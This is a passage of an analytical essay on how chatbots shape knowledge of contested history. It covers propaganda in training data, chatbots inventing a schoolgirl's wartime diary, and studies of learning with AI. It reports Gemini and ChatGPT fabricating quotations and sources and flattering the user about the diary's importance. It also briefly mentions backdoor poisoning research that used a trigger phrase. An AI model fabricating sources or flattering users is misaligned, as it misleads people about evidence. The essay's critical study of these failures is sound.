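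Influence through training is harder to study. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) counted about 40,000 pages from the English-language Pravda site in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. To test whether models learn text from such pages, DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B the opening of a 2023 RT article about supposed American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, and the model completed it almost word for word. The same method did not work for Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, even though Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Most of the Pravda pages are too recent for this model to have learned, so the test could not show whether newer models repeat them.

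DFRLab nevertheless concludes that the pages will "almost certainly skew" future answers, which goes beyond its evidence. It cites research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise a large model. Those documents trained models to produce gibberish after a secret trigger phrase, which is much easier than changing what a model answers about a war that thousands of other documents describe. Developers can also remove the sites from their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a European model whose developers excluded the Pravda network and filtered Russian-language text on sensitive topics more strictly. Filtering by topic, however, could also remove reports by exiled Russian journalists.

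Openly state-run media may be a bigger influence than Pravda. Waight and colleagues found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in one public training collection matched state-scripted or state-selected news. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), Li, Haider and colleagues traced state media from 136 countries in web text used for training. These outlets supplied only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, but 7.8% of all pages in Belarusian and 17.8% of pages in Uyghur, the language of a persecuted minority in China.

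Editorially controlled outlets such as RT also supplied a larger share of the English pages from state-funded media, up from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Independent outlets such as the BBC supplied the rest. Li and colleagues attribute the latest jump to publishers blocking the programs that collect web pages, since independent outlets did this far more often than controlled ones. Pravda's site, by contrast, offers those programs a complete list of its pages. Publishers have good reasons to block them, such as wanting payment for their work, but blocking makes propaganda easier to collect than journalism.

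When Li and colleagues gave models passages from a country's state media, their answers about disputed territories moved towards that country's claims. The effect was largest for articles in English, which governments write mainly for foreigners.

For contested history, the risk depends on how much reliable material is freely available. Bucha is among the best-documented massacres of recent decades, and even the chatbots of 2023 consistently rejected the claim that it was staged. But a village that emptied in 1948 may be described only in a book that chatbots can't access and on a few partisan websites. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that fact-checking articles may greatly improve models' answers once the articles are in the training data. That may be too late to prevent the damage from a false story published last week, but a historian who put a sourced account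 of the village online would still be in time to improve chatbots' answers about it.

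## A wartime diary, and what is lost by not reading the source

Some documents aren't on any website, so a chatbot can't retrieve them. Jordan Sand, a historian of Japan at Georgetown University, asked three chatbots about one of these, a schoolgirl's wartime diary. In *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine* (2026), Sand reports that two invented a diary and the third replied that it knew of no such record.

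The diarist, whom Sand calls Setsuko S., was 16 in 1944. She was an evacuee in rural Shizuoka, where she went to school and worked in an aeroplane factory. She kept the diary as homework. Her family printed it privately in Japanese in 2019, and Sand translated one paragraph for students.

The paragraph is about Saipan, a Pacific island that Japan had ruled since 1914. American forces captured it in July 1944, and many Japanese civilians killed themselves in the last days of the battle. Setsuko wrote her entry on 20 August, more than a month later.

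Setsuko never went to Saipan, so her entry is poor evidence of what happened there but much better evidence of how people in Japan heard about it. Japan had lost direct contact with the island, so the news arrived through the American press. Robert Sherrod of Time magazine first reported the suicides in a sensational account, which Japanese newspapers then exaggerated. Setsuko's entry begins with a newspaper report about a New York Times report. It ends with her wish to become "a Japanese woman no weaker than" the women who had died. That wish must have pleased a patriotic teacher.

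Sand uses the paragraph to make students ask how people know what they know, and what shapes the way they express it. Sand also tells them that in 1946 Setsuko worked as a nanny for an American family in Tokyo, who later helped pay for her college education. Without knowing this, students might take the entry as proof of a fixed national character.

### Two invented diaries

In spring 2026, a misquotation in a student's paper made Sand wonder whether a chatbot had somehow acquired the translation. Sand asked Gemini Pro, the standard version of ChatGPT, and DeepSeek what Setsuko S. wrote about Saipan in her diary.

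Gemini answered that she was a typist for a company on the island, and summarised a diary that began "Now begins our cave life". In the summary, she watches American ships fill the horizon, and her pride and sense of duty turn into disillusionment. A quick Google search led Sand to the opening sentence in popular accounts of the battle, which take it from the diary of an unidentified Japanese soldier. ChatGPT produced several lines of false quotation. DeepSeek correctly replied that it knew of no verifiable source on the diary.

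Gemini also called the diary one of the most powerful civilian testimonies, and ChatGPT called it one of the most frequently cited. Sand regards this as flattery of the user. Such praise could also discourage people from checking the diary, because one that historians often cite hardly seems to need checking.

When Sand asked for sources, both chatbots made up more material. Mike Caulfield told NPR that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again usually improves its answer. That did not work here, but searching for the exact quotation outside the chatbot did.

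Archivists have the same problem with invented documents. The International Committee of the Red Cross, whose archives cover many wars, warns in its *Important notice* that chatbots make up catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents and platforms. Scientific American's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* names two of the inventions, the Journal of International Relief and the International Humanitarian Digital Repository. In a bitter dispute, someone who can't find such a file might suspect the archive of hiding it. The archivist can only reply that the file doesn't exist, which may not remove the suspicion because someone hiding it would say the same thing.

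The ICRC adds that chatbots always produce an answer and cannot indicate that no information exists. Sand similarly suspects that making things up is fundamental to how companies design them. DeepSeek's reply and the many refusals that NewsGuard recorded in 2024 count against both claims, since companies can evidently train a model to admit ignorance.

### Why the chatbots put Setsuko in the battle

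Sand's more serious charge is that the chatbots' inventions followed the most common story. The question did not mention the battle or place Setsuko on the island. She could have honeymooned there after the war, or lived there during the fairly peaceful decades of Japanese rule. The chatbots put her in the battle because most English-language texts that connect Japan with Saipan are about it. Sand calls this the "lowest common denominator problem", in which popular sources crowd out rarer voices.

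The way chatbots choose words can make the imbalance worse. Suppose a model gives a 90% probability to a story about the battle and 10% to one about colonial life. If the program drew at random using these probabilities, it would tell the colonial story one time in ten. But programs often make likely options even likelier before drawing, which makes the text more coherent. If the program squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, the battle's share becomes 0.9² / (0.9² + 0.1²), or about 99%. The colonial story's share falls to about 1.2%, roughly an eighth of the model's original estimate. This example is simplified, because real programs choose one token at a time, and we can't tell from Sand's test what settings Gemini and ChatGPT used.

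Gemini's diary also has a more familiar plot than the real one. Its diarist sees that resistance is futile, as a modern reader would expect, while Setsuko admired the dead and wanted to be like them. A student who read only Gemini's version would not learn how a report from the enemy's press, rewritten as propaganda, could inspire a 16-year-old far from the fighting. A chatbot asked about an unknown villager's diary from 1948 might likewise describe fleeing under shellfire, even if the real villager had left months earlier to stay with relatives in Beirut.

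Part of the imbalance is older than chatbots. Active History's *The Archive is Not a Toy* (2026) criticises talkie, a "vintage" chatbot built on old documents, which answered that it would not let a black professor teach its child. The article blames the developers for using the documents that were easiest to get. It points out that much of the past was never printed, that much of what was printed is not digitised, and that most digitised handwriting has not been transcribed. These gaps limit search engines as much as chatbots, but a chatbot may invent the text of a missing diary, which a search engine would not normally do.

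### One question about one diary

Sand rightly hesitates to draw a general conclusion from a quick search. Even if the three chatbots were a random sample, two failures out of three would be compatible with a failure rate anywhere from 9% to 99%. Sand doesn't give version numbers or say whether the chatbots searched the web. Because the article withholds Setsuko's full name, nobody else can repeat the test exactly. The strongest models of December 2026 may also do better.

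A bigger limitation is that none of the chatbots had access to the diary. The only correct answer was "I don't know", so a program that gave this answer to every question would have passed. A fairer test would mix unpublished diaries with published ones, such as those in Samuel Yamashita's anthology *Leaves from an Autumn of Emergencies*. It would count as errors both invented diaries and denials that a real one exists.

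The test is therefore good evidence that two widely used chatbots could still invent a historical source in 2026, but weak evidence of how often they do. It can't show how well a chatbot would explain the diary if it had the text.

In 2025, Jan Burzlaff, a historian at Cornell University, gave ChatGPT the testimony of Holocaust survivors. One of them, Luisa D., was seven when she fled into the Polish forests in 1942. According to ScienceBlog's *Why ChatGPT Can’t Handle Holocaust Stories*, her mother cut her own finger with a stone and spread the blood on Luisa's lips to relieve her thirst, but ChatGPT's summary left this out.

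Scimex's *Chat GPT overlooks heartbreaking details of the Holocaust* reports Burzlaff's conclusion that AI systems "summarise but do not listen". One omission is weak evidence for so broad a claim, because every summary leaves out most of its source and a tired research assistant might have dropped the same detail. ChatGPT might have supplied it if asked how the mother kept her child alive, but someone who had read only the summary would not have known to ask.

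Some archives now offer chatbots that answer from their own collections. *eLuxemburgensia*, the digital newspaper library of Luxembourg, lets people ask an assistant to summarise what happened on 1 January 1944, and the assistant gives references with its answer. *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of instant history* questions the promise that such tools can supply an account of the past. The date illustrates the problem well, because Germany then occupied Luxembourg and controlled its press. A summary of that day's newspapers would mostly describe what the occupiers allowed people to read. A careful reader could discover this from the references, but a better answer would begin by explaining who controlled the newspapers, which is the same thing Sand's students learn from Setsuko's first line.

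### Advice on growing vegetables

Sand's students have to work out what a source means, whereas a chatbot's reader is given an interpretation. Melumad and Yun ran seven experiments to test whether this makes a difference, reported in *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (PNAS Nexus, 2025).

In the first experiment, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted to plant a vegetable garden. They learned how to do it from either ChatGPT or a Google search, for as long as they liked, and then wrote advice for the friend. The ChatGPT users spent less time learning and writing. In *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*, Melumad describes the advice of people who used a language model as shorter, more generic and less factual. Independent readers, who didn't know which tool the writers had used, found it less helpful.

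The Google users might simply have seen more varied information. To rule this out, the second experiment gave 1,979 people the same facts after a single query, either as linked websites or as one summary. The third compared ordinary Google results on how to live more healthily with Google's AI Overview. The people who read summaries still wrote poorer advice. When Melumad and Yun used a chatbot that offered web links beside its summary, people had little motivation to open them.

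The experiments judged people's knowledge mainly by what they wrote, which also depends on how hard they tried. Hedrih (2026), in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, notes that participants were paid the same regardless of the quality of their advice. Some ChatGPT users may therefore have known as much as the Google users but put less effort into writing. Melumad and Yun argue that people put in less effort because their knowledge was shallower, but a surprise test on the subject would better separate knowledge from effort. An earlier study, described in *More polished, not necessarily more learned*, also found that people researching with a search engine engaged more deeply, while ChatGPT users reported less mental effort.

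The summary readers felt they had learned less, so they had some idea of what they were missing, unlike the overconfident chatbot users Jaidka and colleagues described.

The topics described here were practical, not historical. Websites about vegetable gardens mostly agree, so a summary loses little by merging them. On the refugees of 1948, someone who opens several pages may find Karsh and Khalidi each arguing in their own words, and has to decide what to make of their disagreement. Readers could therefore lose more by relying on a summary for contested history. They could also lose less, if most people who search for the subject open only one page.

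The better recall from AI summaries in the Yale experiments doesn't contradict this, because remembering a few facts is different from being able to explain a subject. Nobody has yet tested both outcomes with the same historical event.

### Judging news without the chatbot

People who read sources also practise judging them. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) at the MIT Media Lab tested what happens to this skill when a chatbot helps. The 67 participants, from the United States and Britain, attended three sessions over four weeks. In each session they judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with GPT-4o, which could search the web and tried to talk them out of wrong answers. Finally, they judged new items alone.

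| Comparison | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| With GPT-4o, compared with before it in the same session | +21.3 points |
| Alone at the end of a session, week 4 compared with week 0 | −15.3 points |
| Alone at the start of a session, week 4 compared with week 0 | −6.8 points (no clear change) |

Press coverage used the second figure. MIT News' *Consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, from June 2026, links to a Fast Company article that reports a 15% decline in people's ability to detect fake news. The third figure is a better measure of lasting ability because it comes from the start of a session, when people had not just spent half an hour or so with a chatbot. That result is compatible with anything from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. So the evidence that GPT-4o damaged people's ability to spot fakes is weak, though it did not clearly improve that ability either.

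No group did the same tasks without GPT-4o, as Rani and colleagues acknowledge. People may have been bored by the third session, or the later items may have been harder. But boredom alone doesn't explain why accuracy fell only on fake items and stayed about the same on real ones, since guessing would have lowered accuracy on both. People seem to have become more willing to accept what they saw.

The 21-point gain is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers started with 55 items and removed the six that GPT-4o got wrong. This left only questions the chatbot could answer correctly.

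Rani and colleagues looked for conversational moves that might help people learn. When GPT-4o asked more guiding questions, people tended to be better at spotting fakes afterwards (a correlation of 0.29), though slightly worse during the conversation. This is plausible, since a chatbot that makes people think might help less at first and more later. But the researchers examined 21 kinds of move, and this result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.047), so it could easily be a chance finding.

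Their account of individual participants is less convincing. They sort people into five "distinct" types, but use the same quote from one participant (P48) to illustrate both a "growing skeptic" and a "dependency developer". P48 had noticed being "fairly passive" while the chatbot checked the facts, which could be a sign of either healthy doubt or dependence.

### Explaining a subject or doing the homework

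Studies of students suggest that a chatbot's effect on learning depends on what they ask it to do. In a Stanford review from November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues found 52 papers with strong causal evidence among 1,686. Students generally learned more when AI explained material or guided their practice than when it produced work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

In one of the trials, Brazilian undergraduates finished a presentation faster with AI but did worse on a surprise test of the concepts. In another, American high school students who used an interactive AI tool outscored those with a digital textbook, both immediately and several days later. In other trials, AI tutors and hints were no better than ordinary materials. Students often enjoyed using the tools even when they learned nothing extra.

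Other reviewers are more optimistic. *The calculator analogy* summarises four large meta-analyses from 2025, which pool the results of many studies, and all four found moderate to large gains in knowledge and achievement. The Stanford reviewers were stricter about which studies they included, and only 32 of the 201 trials and similar studies in their latest batch met their standard. Pooling weaker studies makes the average more precise but doesn't remove their flaws.

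Most of the newer research is about science and computing, and it doesn't show whether gains last longer than about a week. It is still reasonable to expect a similar difference in history. One student might ask a chatbot to explain how Japanese newspapers got news from Saipan, then read Setsuko's entry and have to connect the explanation to it. Another might ask the chatbot to write the essay about her, and can then hand it in without reading the essay or the entry.

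### Historians who use chatbots in archives

Historians also use language models to find sources. In *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery* (2026), the historian Mark Humphries argues that OpenAI's newest model can research an open historical question from start to finish. The question was who made an anonymous album of drawings from 1808, now at Yale University. According to Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra identifies author of 1808 album in 22 minutes* (2026), the model compared documents from the period, named a probable author, and found a reference to a 162-page diary that Humphries had not known about. The diary supported the identification.

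This is almost the reverse of Sand's experience. GPT-6.2 Astra is newer than the models Sand tried, but that is probably not the only reason for the difference. It had documents to search, and its answer led to a real diary that a person could read, while Gemini and ChatGPT had no document and offered nothing Sand could check. The question was also easier to settle, because "Who drew this?" has one correct answer, while "What shaped this girl's view of the war?" calls for an interpretation.

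We can't infer a success rate from one case that was written up because it succeeded, either. In *The Implications of Fast History* (2026), Humphries reports that some readers did not accept the case as representative of what historians do. Identifying a document's author is only part of a historian's work, but it can take months, and a tool that does it in 22 minutes could bring many neglected documents to light. That would help with the problem Sand describes, because a model can draw on rarer voices only if someone has found their writing and made it readable.

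Transcription and translation could help in the same way. Few people can read eighteenth-century handwriting, Ottoman Turkish or a Japanese school diary, but anyone can photograph a page and ask a chatbot to transcribe and translate it. The result needs checking, because a model that got 99% of characters right would still make 20 errors on a page of 2,000 characters. Most would be harmless, but a wrong digit could change a date or a death toll.

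Translation also involves choices that a reader can't see. Japanese newspapers in 1944 praised mass deaths in battle as *gyokusai*, literally the shattering of a jewel. Translating this as "mass suicide" removes the praise, while "honourable death" repeats it as if the translator agreed. A good human translator adds a note. A chatbot's user can ask for the original word and its literal meaning, which is worth doing for any word that the two sides of a dispute would translate differently.

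### Who would otherwise have read the diary

Without a chatbot's summary of a primary source, most people still wouldn't read the source itself. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites an estimate that up to 68% of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to a website. Many of those searches were presumably for things like the weather, so the figure for history could be lower, but few of the searches that did end in a click can have led to an archive.

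AI answers don't necessarily make people less curious. ProMarket describes a field experiment in which AI Overviews affected clicks to other sites mainly when they appeared at the top of the results. People who saw the overviews did not find it measurably easier to get information. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) found in browsing data that language model use was associated with greater individual exploration of the web. Curious people may be more likely to take up chatbots, so this doesn't show that chatbots cause the exploration.

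Someone who would never have opened an archive loses little by reading an accurate summary, and may save time and become interested in the subject. But an invented diary leaves that person with a false memory of a source. Students and journalists can lose more from even an accurate summary, because they need to know who wrote a document, when, and whose information the writer relied on.

Sand's students could read Setsuko's diary because Sand had a copy, knew Japanese, chose a paragraph and explained where Setsuko got her news. A chatbot given Sand's translation and notes might be able to ask a student outside Georgetown the same questions, such as how a girl in Shizuoka could know what had happened on Saipan. Someone would first have to put the text online, with the family's permission.
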